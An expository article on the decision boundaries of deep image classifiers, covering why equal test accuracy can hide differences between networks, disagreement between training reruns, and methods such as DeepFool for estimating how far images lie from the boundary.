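# The decision boundaries of deep image classifiers, and what accuracy does not show about them

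## What a decision boundary is and what accuracy measures

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "frog". Most classifiers in current research are deep neural networks, which pass the image through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training adjusts the numbers in those layers (the weights) until the network correctly labels most of a large set of example images. The network's decision boundary is the set of inputs at which an arbitrarily small change can alter the label.

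Researchers usually compare classifiers by test accuracy, the share of correct answers on a fixed set of images not used in training. A network mislabels an image exactly when the image lies on the wrong side of some boundary, so accuracy depends on where the boundaries lie. But many different boundaries give the same accuracy, because accuracy is a single number and a boundary is a surface in a space with thousands of dimensions.

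### From pixels to labels

A digital image is a list of numbers. The usual small-scale test bed for image classifiers is CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes each image as 32 pixels wide and 32 high, stored as 1,024 red, 1,024 green and 1,024 blue values. Every image is therefore a point in a space with 3,072 coordinates, and two images that differ slightly in a few pixels are close together in that space. Each value has 256 possible levels, so the number of possible images of this size has 7,399 digits. Nearly all of them would look like television static rather than photographs.

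A classifier is then a function on this space. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, write it as a map from an input x to a list of raw scores, called logits, with one for each class. The class with the highest logit is the prediction. Only the order of the logits affects the prediction, so logits of 7, 3 and 1 give the same prediction as logits of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1.

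How a network computes logits from pixels depends on its architecture. A convolutional network runs small filters over the image, and each filter detects a specific feature across the input, according to the glossary of the US standards institute NIST (2025). The ResNet family, used in a large share of boundary experiments, is convolutional. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and processes them much as a language model processes words. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design and noted that it assumes little about images. Convolutional layers have local neighbourhoods built in, whereas the transformer's attention layers connect every patch with every other, and the network has to learn from data which patches are adjacent.

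The function a network learns also depends on chance. A training seed is the number that starts the random-number generator, and it typically fixes the initial weights and the order of the training images. Two runs with the same architecture and images but different seeds end with different weights, and so learn somewhat different functions.

### Regions, boundaries and junctions

A class region is the set of all inputs to which a network gives the same label. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) describes these regions as a partition of the input space. They fill the whole space, including images of pure static, because the network returns some label for every input.

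For two classes i and j, the logit gap at x is zᵢ(x) − zⱼ(x), where zᵢ(x) is the logit of class i. It is positive where i outscores j, negative where j outscores i, and zero where the two tie. The boundary between i and j consists of the points where the gap is zero and no third class scores higher:

zᵢ(x) = zⱼ(x) ≥ zₖ(x) for every other class k.

The decision boundary is the union of these pieces over all pairs of classes. Ten classes make 45 pairs, though some pairs may share no boundary.

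To illustrate the condition on third classes, suppose a toy network classifies images with only two pixels, whose brightnesses p and q lie between 0 and 1. Its logits are 4p for cat, 4q for dog and a constant 2 for frog.

| Pixels (p, q) | Cat | Dog | Frog | Where the point lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.3) | 3.6 | 1.2 | 2 | inside the cat region |
| (0.8, 0.8) | 3.2 | 3.2 | 2 | on the cat–dog boundary |
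| (0.5, 0.2) | 2 | 0.8 | 2 | on the cat–frog boundary |
| (0.3, 0.3) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2 | inside the frog region |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 2 | at the junction of all three |

The cat and dog scores are equal along the entire diagonal of the square, but only the upper half of the diagonal is part of the decision boundary. At (0.3, 0.3), cat and dog tie for second place, and the frog score is 0.8 higher, so a slight change to either pixel does not change the label.

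Some papers omit the condition that the tied logits must be the highest of all. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) includes it, but *Characterizing the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2019) defines the boundary between two classes by the tie alone. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) do the same in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*. The omission doesn't affect their measurements, because their search accepts only points where some other class has overtaken the original one. It would matter to anyone who solved the tie equation directly, because many of the solutions would be points like (0.3, 0.3), where the two classes tie but a third scores higher.

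*Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) defines the decision boundary using class regions instead of logits. It takes the topological boundary of each region (the points with both members and non-members of the region arbitrarily near) and combines these into one set. For most purposes this is the same surface as the one defined by logits, but the two can differ in unusual cases. For example, if the cat logit's lead over the dog logit shrinks to zero at one point and then grows again, the logits tie there even though the label is "cat" on every side.

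A single equation normally removes one dimension, so the boundary in CIFAR-10's image space is a surface of 3,071 dimensions. Where three regions meet, two equations must hold at once, so these junctions normally have 3,070 dimensions. On a flat plane through the space, a boundary appears as a line and a junction as a point. Kiseleva (2026), in *Boundary-Aware Quantization*, explains why junctions on a plane nearly always join three regions rather than four. If four classes have logits u, −u, v and −v + δ on a plane with coordinates u and v, all four regions meet at the origin when δ is exactly zero. When δ is 0.2, the meeting point splits into two three-way junctions, at (−0.1, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1), with a short stretch of boundary between them. A four-way junction requires four logits to be exactly equal at one point, which even a tiny change to the network can undo, while a three-way junction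 normally just shifts a little.

The decision boundary can run very close to an ordinary photograph. An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that it crosses the boundary and the network misclassifies it. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data so that the network learns to classify them correctly. Standard training uses only ordinary images.

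### Two meanings of "near the boundary"

A small shift in the boundary changes only the labels of inputs close to it. Many experiments therefore focus on a boundary band, the inputs near a particular network's boundary. There are two ways to define "near", and they select different sets of images.

Boundary distance is a geometric measure of how close an input is to the decision boundary. It is the length of the smallest change to the input that reaches the boundary, usually the Euclidean (L2) length, which is the square root of the summed squares of the pixel changes. Lee and colleagues define the band around the boundary as all inputs within some distance τ of it. Nobody can compute the exact distance for a deep network of realistic size, so Lee and colleagues instead collect the images where the gap between the two highest logits is small, which takes one pass through the network per image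 to check.

The substitution works only if a small gap means a small distance. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that the gap is a difference between outputs, while the distance is measured in input space. In the two-pixel network, the point (0.3, 0.3) has a gap of 0.8 and lies 0.2 from the nearest boundary. Dividing all three logits by ten changes no labels and leaves the boundary in place, so the distance is still 0.2, but the gap drops to 0.08. A cut-off of 0.1 on the gap would therefore put the point in the rescaled network's band but not in the original's.

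Choosing a fixed share of the images, such as the 20% with the smallest gaps, corrects for differences in overall scale between networks, but not for scores that change quickly in one part of the space and slowly in another. Suppose one image has a gap of 0.5 in a place where the gap shrinks by only 0.1 per unit of distance, so the boundary is about 5 units away. Another image has a gap of 2, but there the gap shrinks by 10 per unit, so the boundary is 0.2 units away. Ranking by gap would pick the first image as the borderline case, although the second is much closer to the boundary. If the gap can never change faster than some known rate, a large gap guarantees a minimum distance to the boundary, but a small gap does not guarantee that the boundary is close.

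Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, measured how closely the two rankings agree in 19 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. They ran an attack on all 10,000 test images to estimate each image's distance to the boundary, defining distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. They then compared the ranking by distance with the ranking by logit gap, using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair of images and 0 when they agree on half the pairs. Seventeen of the networks scored between 0.68 and 0.82. The other two scored 0.43 and 0.28, and at 0.28 the rankings put more than a third of all pairs in opposite orders. The logit gap is therefore a decent substitute for distance in most of these networks, but a bad one in two of them.

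Accuracy does not show whether a network's correlation is high or low. The network with the correlation of 0.28 labels 84.4% of the test images correctly, and another network on the list, with a correlation of 0.74, labels 84.6% correctly. These results concern only adversarially trained networks. Ngnawé and colleagues doubt that the distance would help much to identify vulnerable images in fragile networks, where every image lies close to the boundary.

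### What accuracy counts

Test accuracy is the fraction of images in a finite sample whose predicted label matches the true one. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 from each class, and the other 50,000 images in the dataset are used for training. Each test image thus accounts for 0.01 percentage points of accuracy. If a network's true accuracy on images of this kind is 95%, random variation in which 10,000 images are in the test set gives its score a standard error of about 0.2 points, and a smaller difference between two published scores may mean very little.

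The larger standard benchmark is ImageNet, whose yearly challenge used 1,000 categories. According to ImageNet (2012), the challenge dataset has 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each category) and 100,000 test images. The organisers released labels for the validation images but not for the test images, so most published ImageNet accuracies are measured on the validation set. The challenge popularised two scores, which the survey *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025) describes. Top-1 accuracy is the share of images for which the network's first choice is the true label, and top-5 accuracy is the share for which the true label is among the network's five most confident outputs. Top-1 accuracy is the relevant score here because the decision boundary is where the network's first choice changes.

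Either way, the score depends only on which regions the test images fall into. Suppose the test set for the two-pixel network is a cat at (0.9, 0.3), a dog at (0.2, 0.9) and a frog at (0.1, 0.1). The network classifies all three correctly. Lowering the frog logit from 2 to 1.2 moves the junction from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.3), shrinks the frog region from 25% of the square to 9%, and changes the label of the point (0.4, 0.2) from frog to cat. The new network still classifies all three images correctly, so both networks have 100% accuracy, even though they label 16% of the square differently.

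Test images come from the same source as the training images, so accuracy is a fair estimate of how the network will do on more pictures like them, which is often all a user wants to know. Lee and colleagues call test accuracy a "sparse approximation" of the input domain, and numerically they are right, since the test set has 10,000 images and the number of possible inputs has 7,399 digits. This is a weaker criticism than it sounds, because most of those inputs are static that no camera will ever produce.

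### The claim that accuracy conceals differences

Lee and colleagues make the general claim that two models with similar overall accuracy may still differ substantially in the geometry of their decision boundaries, and so behave inconsistently near those boundaries. They use this claim to motivate their work on splitting networks into smaller parts, and do not measure it in the passage where they state it. *Rashomon Alignment* (2026) likewise starts from the premise that accuracy alone cannot show whether two models make errors in the same places or have similar boundaries.

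It is easy to find pairs of networks to which the claim might apply. Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared one of their vision transformers with a large ResNet, which processes images quite differently, after both had trained on the same set of about 300 million images. The transformer averaged 87.76% accuracy on ImageNet and the ResNet 87.54%. On CIFAR-10 they averaged 99.42% and 99.37%, a difference of five images in 10,000.

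Classifiers with the same architecture and similar accuracy can still behave differently. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (2026) describes an experiment on classifier heads, the last stage of a network, which turns an internal summary of the input into logits. The heads used the same summaries, and the runs varied only in their random starting weights. The heads had similar accuracy but differed substantially in how often a search for a counterfactual (an altered input that gets a different label) succeeded. However, their boundaries lie in the space of summaries, so the result may not hold in pixel space.

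The claim that models *can* differ is also rather weak, and the two frog thresholds already prove it. It is harder to establish how much the networks that people actually train differ, and whether they differ near images that anyone would feed to them. There is some reason to expect modest differences, since networks that learn from the same photographs and separate nearly all of the test images correctly have to put their boundaries somewhere between the same clusters of points. Paiton and colleagues examined the boundary around 100 CIFAR-10 test images and found that the training method affected its distance and curvature much more than architecture or test accuracy did. Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to the boundary when the training methods differ. Networks with the same training method had much the same distances and curvature even when their accuracies were different.

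## How two networks can score the same and decide differently

A network assigns a class to every possible input, but its training set gives the right answer for only a finite number of them. Suppose the inputs are points on a line, with class A between 0 and 1 and class B between 3 and 4. One classifier switches from A to B at 1.1 and another switches at 2.9. Both score 100%, and both would do so on a larger test set, because every test point comes from one of those two ranges. But they disagree on everything between 1.1 and 2.9. The A point at 1 is 0.1 from the first boundary and 1.9 from the second, so moving it 0.2 towards class B changes the first classifier's answer but not the second's.

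CIFAR-10 has far more space than this between its training images. How much that matters depends on the inputs, because ordinary photographs will probably rarely fall in that space, while someone making adversarial examples can aim for it.

### Equal totals and averages

Two networks that both score 100% cannot disagree on the test images themselves. If two networks have the same lower accuracy a on n test images, each gets (1 − a)n of them wrong. Where both are right they give the same label, so they can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong. There are at most 2(1 − a)n of these, and the networks disagree on that many when they have no errors in common, which is possible whenever a is at least one half. They disagree on none when they give the same wrong labels to the same images. At 95% accuracy on 10,000 images, each network makes 500 errors, and the two can disagree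 on anywhere from 0 to 1,000 images.

Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* that the rate at which two networks disagree is at most the sum of their error rates, even when their accuracies differ. High accuracy therefore limits disagreement on test images. If both networks are 99% accurate, they can disagree on at most 200 of 10,000 images.

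Accuracy also averages over easy and borderline images. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 test images lie in the boundary band of a reference network, which we use so that networks P and Q are scored on the same images. P labels 80% of the images in the band correctly and 98.75% of the others, which makes 1,600 + 7,900 = 9,500 correct answers. Q gets 75% right in the band and 100% outside it, which makes 1,500 + 8,000 = 9,500. Both have 95% accuracy, although Q makes 500 errors in the band and P makes 400. Because the band holds a fifth of the images, the five-point difference inside it changes overall accuracy by only one point, which the 1.25-point difference outside it offsets. Even if two networks each got 80% of the band right, they could still disagree on 800 of its images if their errors didn't overlap.

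### How often reruns disagree

The arithmetic only limits how much two networks can disagree. To measure the actual disagreement, researchers train the same architecture on the same images several times with different seeds. They call the disagreement rate between two of these trained networks "churn", and use the same word when they compare a network with an updated version.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five datasets, changing the initial weights, the image order and the random alterations to the training images each time. Besides CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, they used CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), iNaturalist (photographs of plant and animal species) and SVHN (digits from house numbers). The ceiling in the table is twice the error rate.

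| Dataset | Network | Accuracy | Ceiling on churn | Measured churn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-56 | 94.0% | 12.1% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-56 | 73.3% | 53.5% | 26.8% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-v2-50 | 76.0% | 48.0% | 15.2% |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-v2-50 | 61.0% | 78.1% | 27.0% |
| SVHN | LeNet5 | 87.2% | 25.7% | 14.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy between training reruns was only 0.11 points, yet two typical reruns gave different labels to about 570 of the 10,000 test images. The rate of such disagreement, called churn, can also differ between datasets with similar accuracy. It is much higher on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet, although accuracies on the two are within three points of each other.

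Bhojanapalli and colleagues also report churn separately for images that a network got right and images it got wrong, which lets us estimate how the average pair of CIFAR-10 networks differs. Each network mislabels about 603 images. Both mislabel about 357 of the same images, and they give the same wrong label on roughly 280 of those. If the errors had fallen at random, the two networks would have shared only about 36. Each network is right on 246 images that the other gets wrong, and in the remaining 80 or so disagreements both are wrong but give different labels. So reruns make many of the same mistakes, but they still disagree on about half the maximum number of images that their accuracy allows.

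Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 ResNet-20 networks and kept those whose accuracy was close to the best in the pool, with a tolerance that ranged from 0.1 to 3 points. They then measured ambiguity, the share of test images on which at least two of the remaining networks disagree. On CIFAR-10, where average accuracy was about 86%, ambiguity reached about 50%. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures where average accuracy was around 93%, it was usually below 20%. Ambiguity is much higher than churn, the share of images on which two given networks disagree. If 99 networks label an image "cat" and one labels it "dog", the image counts fully towards ambiguity, but only 2% of the possible pairs disagree on it.

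Networks that start from pretrained weights disagree much less. Banerjee, Marrinan and colleagues (2024) took a vision transformer already trained on ImageNet and trained only a new final layer, 90 times, to separate vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 (*Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing*). Five of these networks with about 99.2% accuracy disagreed with the others on an average of 45 to 49 of the 8,000 test images, or about 0.6%. That is a small share of the images, but each network makes only about 64 errors. The reruns also shared every layer but the last, so this is a much weaker test than training from scratch.

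### What makes the reruns differ

In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, Bhojanapalli and colleagues removed the sources of randomness one at a time from a smaller ResNet. With everything random, churn was 8.0%. Giving all runs the same initial weights reduced it to 5.7%, while giving them only the same sequence of training images made almost no difference (7.9%). With both fixed, churn fell to zero on ordinary processors but was still 3.7% on graphics processors, the usual hardware for training. Graphics processors do not always do arithmetic in the same order, which changes the rounding, and the weights of supposedly identical runs diverged within 100 training steps.

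Other researchers rank the sources differently. In a small convolutional network that Banerjee and colleagues trained from scratch on the vehicle and animal task, the image order mattered more. Pairs that differed only in their initial weights disagreed on 270 to 481 of the 8,000 test images, and pairs that differed only in image order disagreed on 218 to 1,174. (Some of the networks in the second group were a few points less accurate, which raises the upper figure.)

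The ranking may not matter much, because training is so sensitive that almost any early difference is enough to change the resulting network. Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much churn as changing everything. Jordan (2023) repeated their experiment in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* and got the same result, though it depended on the length of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) copied a network during training, slightly altered one copy, then trained both identically. Altering one weight early on reliably led the copies to different solutions, while the same change later did not. Pretrained networks were far more stable. Kwok and colleagues judged the solutions different mainly because the training loss rose along the straight line between the two sets of weights,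 and they did not measure churn.

### Comparing distributions of logit gaps

Churn depends only on which side of the boundary each image falls. Banerjee, Cannon and colleagues compare the logit gaps instead in *Robust Nonparametric Hypothesis Testing to Understand Variability in Training Neural Networks* (2023), and they developed the method further in the 2024 paper. With two classes, each image has a single logit gap. For each network, they plot the share of test images whose gap is at most t against t. They average this curve over many reruns to get a reference.

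The standard way to compare two such curves is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which uses the largest vertical distance between them. With thousands of images, however, it rejects networks for trivial differences. Banerjee and colleagues therefore look for the smallest share of the network's test images that they would have to discount to bring its curve close enough to the reference. They call this share the trimming level. A level near zero means the network is typical of its training procedure.

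Networks with nearly the same accuracy had very different trimming levels. One pair scored 91.58% and 91.57%, with levels of 0.005 and 0.134. Another scored 91.11% and 91.18%, with levels of 0.002 and 0.201. In the second pair, the atypical network also disagreed with the other reruns more often, on an average of 552 images compared with 472. In the 2023 experiments, the curves kept moving closer to the reference after accuracy had largely stopped improving.

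This is good evidence that networks with the same accuracy can compute different functions, but weaker evidence that their decision boundaries differ. Doubling all of a network's logits would stretch its curve and raise its trimming level without changing any labels. The curve also doesn't show which image had which gap, so two networks with identical curves could be unsure about entirely different images. In practice, trimming level and disagreement are related. Pairs in which both networks had trimming levels of at most 0.05 disagreed on no more than 591 images, compared with a maximum of 1,184 over all pairs.

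### Noise on hard images

A sceptic could attribute the disagreement in these figures mostly to noise on hard images, with no real difference between the networks. Jordan's results are the best support for this view. Jordan trained a nine-layer ResNet 60,000 times on CIFAR-10. The average accuracy was 94.42%, and the best and worst runs were 1.4 points apart. But the higher-scoring runs were not really better. When Jordan split the test set in half, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. Jordan estimates that true accuracy, meaning accuracy on unlimited images of the same kind, has a standard deviation of 0.033 points between runs. For 1,000 networks trained on ImageNet, the estimate was 0.034 points.

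Errors on different images were also nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of runs got one particular image right and 60.7% got another right. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and the actual figure was 21.83%. A rerun is therefore rather like tossing a separate weighted coin for each image. Disagreement between runs is concentrated on images that many runs get right and many get wrong. On the second image, one of two runs will be right and the other wrong about 48% of the time, compared with 2% for an image that 99% of runs get right.

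Jordan relies on a finding by Jiang and colleagues that the share of runs choosing a label is close to the chance that the label is correct. For example, of the images that 30% of runs label "cat", about 30% are cats. With only two classes, this makes churn equal to the error rate. On such an image, a random run is wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, and two random runs disagree with the same probability. Churn and error are almost equal for the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks of Bhojanapalli and colleagues. On ImageNet, churn is 15% and the error rate is 24%, so the reruns there share more mistakes than this rule predicts.

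If the disagreement is random scatter around a common boundary, averaging the logits of many runs should remove most of it. Banerjee and colleagues found that it does. Ensembles of three small networks disagreed with a reference ensemble of 800 on an average of 191 of the 8,000 test images, compared with 63 for ensembles of 30 and 29 for ensembles of 200. Accuracy rose only from 91.85% to 92.24% over the same range, so it reflected little of the change. Models can still agree and all be wrong, as Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) point out in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, which used text and tabular data.

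So "noise" fairly describes how the differences arise, but they are still real, because anyone who uses a single network gets one fixed boundary with its own errors. The amount of noise depends on the training method as well as the images. Bhojanapalli and colleagues trained networks in pairs, with a penalty for giving different probabilities, and then compared networks from separate runs. Churn on ImageNet fell from 15.2% to 11.5%, while accuracy rose by less than a point. Shamir and Coviello (2020), in *Anti-Distillation*, studied ensembles of two networks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Separately trained ensembles disagreed on 0.64% of the test images. Training the two members of each ensemble to be less correlated cut this to about 0.37%, and accuracy stayed at 99.2%.

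Which images are hard also depends partly on the network. In *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, Daga and Ramu (2026) measured how quickly networks forgot individual training images they had learned. On a set of retinal scans, the rank correlation between runs of the same architecture was 0.45 for one architecture and 0.59 for the other, but only 0.30 between a ResNet and a vision transformer.

Vision scientists have found differences between training runs that look more systematic than chance. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020) showed in *Individual differences among deep neural network models* that changing only the initial weights substantially alters a network's internal representations, even though accuracy stays similar. Fung, Murty and Rahnev (2025), in *Large behavioral differences among deep neural networks that share the same architecture*, studied behaviour on three tasks that people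 had already done (naming objects, reading digits and judging the tilt of a striped pattern). They trained as many copies of each architecture as there were people, 20 to 60 depending on the task. The copies had similar accuracy on validation images, but on new images some were reliably more accurate than others or consistently favoured certain answers.

Fung and colleagues also correlated the copies' responses image by image, and the average correlation between copies ranged from 0.203 to 0.836. That range covers confidence and reaction time as well as accuracy, so it cannot be converted into a disagreement rate. *Human-like individual differences emerge from random weight initializations in neural networks* reports a similar pattern in digit recognition, where a network that resembled a particular person on one of these measures tended to resemble the same person on the others.

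Reliable differences in accuracy seem to conflict with Jordan's finding that no seed is really better than another. The choice of test images may explain the conflict, because Jordan's finding holds only when the test images are the same kind as the training images. When Jordan tested the ImageNet networks on sketches instead of photographs, the standard deviation of true accuracy rose from 0.034 to 0.257 points. With that much variation, the best and worst of 50 reruns will differ on average by more than a point in their accuracy on sketches.

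## How far the boundary lies from an image

A correctly classified image adds the same amount to test accuracy whether the decision boundary is 0.1 or 10 units away. For a deep network, researchers can only estimate this distance, and the estimate depends partly on how well they search for the nearest boundary point.

### Why nobody can compute it exactly

Proving that the boundary is at least 0.25 from a CIFAR-10 image means showing that no change shorter than 0.25, in a space with 3,072 dimensions, alters the predicted class. Many image networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers as they are and turn negative numbers into zero. Each unit is therefore either on or off, and the network follows a different linear formula for each on-off pattern. A network with n units can have up to 2ⁿ patterns.

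Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network changes its label within a given distance of an input. They showed how to turn any 3-SAT problem (which asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula) into a network and an input, so that a nearby input with a different label exists exactly when the formula can be satisfied. A fast exact method that worked for every network would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly, which most computer scientists think is impossible. The proof covers the worst case, and the problem may be easier for networks trained on photographs.

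The distance to the boundary is also hard to approximate with a guarantee. According to *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018), if distance is measured as the sum of the absolute pixel changes, no fast algorithm can guarantee an answer within a factor of about ln n of the true distance for a network with n neurons, unless P = NP. For a million neurons, that factor is about 14.

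A solver can compute the exact distance to the boundary for very small networks. Marro and Lombardi did this for networks with about 2,000 to 80,000 weights, compared with more than 20 million in a ResNet-50. They measured distance as the largest change to any single pixel value. The project took about 45,000 core-hours, and the solver did not solve 12% of the MNIST cases and 16% of the CIFAR-10 cases. The best CIFAR-10 network was only 56% accurate.

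### Estimating the distance from the slope

A good first estimate needs only the logit gap and how fast it changes. Let g(x) be the gap between the predicted class and some other class. Its gradient ∇g(x) points in the direction in which the gap grows fastest, and the gradient's length ‖∇g(x)‖ is the growth per unit of distance in that direction. For a small change δ,

g(x + δ) ≈ g(x) + ∇g(x) · δ.

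On the boundary between the two classes the gap is zero, so δ has to satisfy ∇g(x) · δ = −g(x). A change of length ‖δ‖ can reduce the gap by at most ‖∇g(x)‖ × ‖δ‖, and it achieves this only if it points directly against the gradient. The shortest change that closes the gap therefore has length

|g(x)| / ‖∇g(x)‖.

If the gap is 2 and the gradient has length 8, the gap shrinks by 8 per unit of distance, so the boundary is about 2 / 8 = 0.25 away.

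Unlike the logit gap alone, this estimate accounts for how fast the gap changes. Rescaling every logit by the same factor also leaves the estimate unchanged, because the gap and its gradient both change by that factor. The estimate is exact for the two-pixel network because its logits are linear. At (0.3, 0.3), the frog logit is 0.8 higher than the cat logit and the gradient of the gap has length 4, so the distance is 0.8 / 4 = 0.2.

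With more than two classes, one estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class and takes the smallest. The class with the nearest boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. Suppose a network classifies an image as a cat, and the dog score is 2 below the cat score and the truck score is 3 below. If the gradients of these score gaps have lengths 8 for dog and 20 for truck, the dog boundary is about 0.25 away and the truck boundary about 0.15.

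*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) explains that the same division gives a guaranteed minimum distance when the gradient's length has a known upper limit. If the gradient in the example has a length of at most 40 everywhere, the boundary is at least 2 / 40 = 0.05 away. The real distance is often much larger than this minimum, since the steepest slope may be nowhere near the image.

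### DeepFool and upper bounds

The slope usually changes on the way to the boundary, so a single step tends to miss. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) repeats the step. The algorithm estimates the distance to the boundary with each rival class, moves the image to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gaps and gradients there, and moves again until the label changes. The size of the total change is its estimate of the distance from the original image to the boundary. Because the steps may stop exactly on the boundary, the algorithm lengthens the total change by 2% to push the image across.

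Suppose the gap at distance t along a line is 2 − 8t + 4t². The first step goes to t = 0.25, where the gap is still 0.25 and the downward slope has decreased from 8 to 6. The second step adds 0.25 / 6 and reaches 0.2917. A third reaches 0.2929, which is correct to four decimal places, so the one-step estimate was about 15% too short.

DeepFool finds much smaller changes than the fast gradient sign method, an older technique that takes one step using only the signs of the gradient. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average change was 2.3% of the image's length as a vector with DeepFool and 12% with the older method. Both methods were tested on the same boundary, so the older figure overstated the distance about fivefold.

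A search for the smallest change that gives an image a different label yields an upper bound on the image's distance from the boundary. If the classifier labels the altered image differently, the straight line between it and the original must cross a boundary, so the distance is no greater than the size of the change. The boundary may be closer in a direction the search didn't cover. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues say that their algorithm is greedy and may not find the smallest change.

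*SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) showed more clearly how much longer DeepFool's changes are than necessary. The shortest change must end exactly on the boundary and meet it at a right angle, since otherwise a slight turn would shorten it. Many of DeepFool's changes could be about 10% shorter and still change the label, and many meet the boundary at a slant. The refined algorithm runs DeepFool until the label changes, turns the whole change towards the gradient at the point it has reached, and repeats. On the same CIFAR-10 network, the median distance fell from 0.15 to 0.10, but the search took 32 gradient computations instead of 14. A difference of a third between two published distances may therefore be due entirely to the search algorithm.

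Good searches seem to estimate the distance to the boundary well, at least on networks small enough for the exact distance to be computed. On such networks, Marro and Lombardi compared the exact distance with the shortest change that any of seven methods found. That change was too long by an average of 4.1% on MNIST and 2.2% on CIFAR-10, and the errors were regular enough that a linear correction would remove most of them. Nobody can repeat this comparison on a ResNet-50. *Understanding the geometry of deep learning with decision boundary volume* (2026) reports that searches that follow gradients work poorly for points far from the training data, because the gradients there are often close to zero.

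The original DeepFool experiments gave mixed evidence about how accuracy relates to distance from the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested two networks on each of three datasets and divided each distance by the length of the image vector.

| Dataset | Network | Test error | Average relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LeNet | 1% | 0.20 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 1.7% | 0.11 |
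| CIFAR-10 | Network in Network | 11.5% | 0.023 |
| CIFAR-10 | LeNet | 22.6% | 0.030 |
| ImageNet | GoogLeNet | 31.3% | 0.0019 |
| ImageNet | CaffeNet | 42.6% | 0.0027 |

The more accurate network had the more distant boundary on MNIST and the closer one on the other two datasets. Six networks are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that higher accuracy does not always come with a larger distance.

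### The nearest direction and a random one

Boundary distance is the distance from an image to the boundary in the direction where the boundary is closest. To measure the distance in an arbitrary direction, researchers use bisection. They move along that direction until the label changes, then repeatedly test the midpoint between the last point with the old label and the first with a new one. If the label is the same at 4 units and different at 8, ten halvings locate the crossing to within 0.004 units. This method finds a crossing, but it can miss an earlier one if the first steps jump over a thin region with a different label.

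The distance to the nearest point on the boundary can be far smaller than the distance along a random direction, because in a space with many dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to any particular direction. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values, so the cosine of the angle is typically about 1/√3072, or 1/55. A flat boundary 0.25 away at its nearest point would be around 14 units away along a typical random line. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about one of its 256 brightness levels, which is invisible. A change of 14 alters each value by a quarter of the full range. A network can therefore keep the same label under heavy random noise but change it after a tiny, well-chosen alteration.

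### Fifty directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues fill in part of the space between these two extremes. They look for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest boundary in a direction at right angles to the first, then at right angles to both, and so on. To find the m-th change δₘ, they minimise

1 / L(x + δₘ) + κ‖δₘ‖,

where L is the cross-entropy loss, which rises as the network gives the true class less probability. The first term rewards a wrong answer and the second a short change, and a binary search chooses the weight κ. The result has to satisfy three conditions: another class must score higher than the true one, every pixel value must stay between 0 and 1, and δₘ must be at right angles to all the earlier changes.

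The last two conditions must hold at the same time. Some earlier studies chose perpendicular directions first and then clipped pixel values that fell outside the valid range, which changes the directions. When Paiton and colleagues reproduced two such methods on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular.

Paiton and colleagues studied two ResNet-50s and two WideResNet-70s (a wider and deeper relative). One network of each kind had standard training and the other had adversarial training with changes of length 0.5. They tested the networks on 100 CIFAR-10 images, ten per class, that the networks classified correctly. The search found 50 directions for every image, out of a possible 3,072. They also sampled 100 random directions within the subspaces spanned by these directions and used binary search to find the boundary along each.

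On ordinary test images, the standard ResNet-50 was 95.25% accurate and the adversarially trained one 90.83%. For changes of length 0.25 in the direction where the boundary is nearest, the paper reports accuracies of 1.91% for the standard network and 79.93% for the adversarially trained one.

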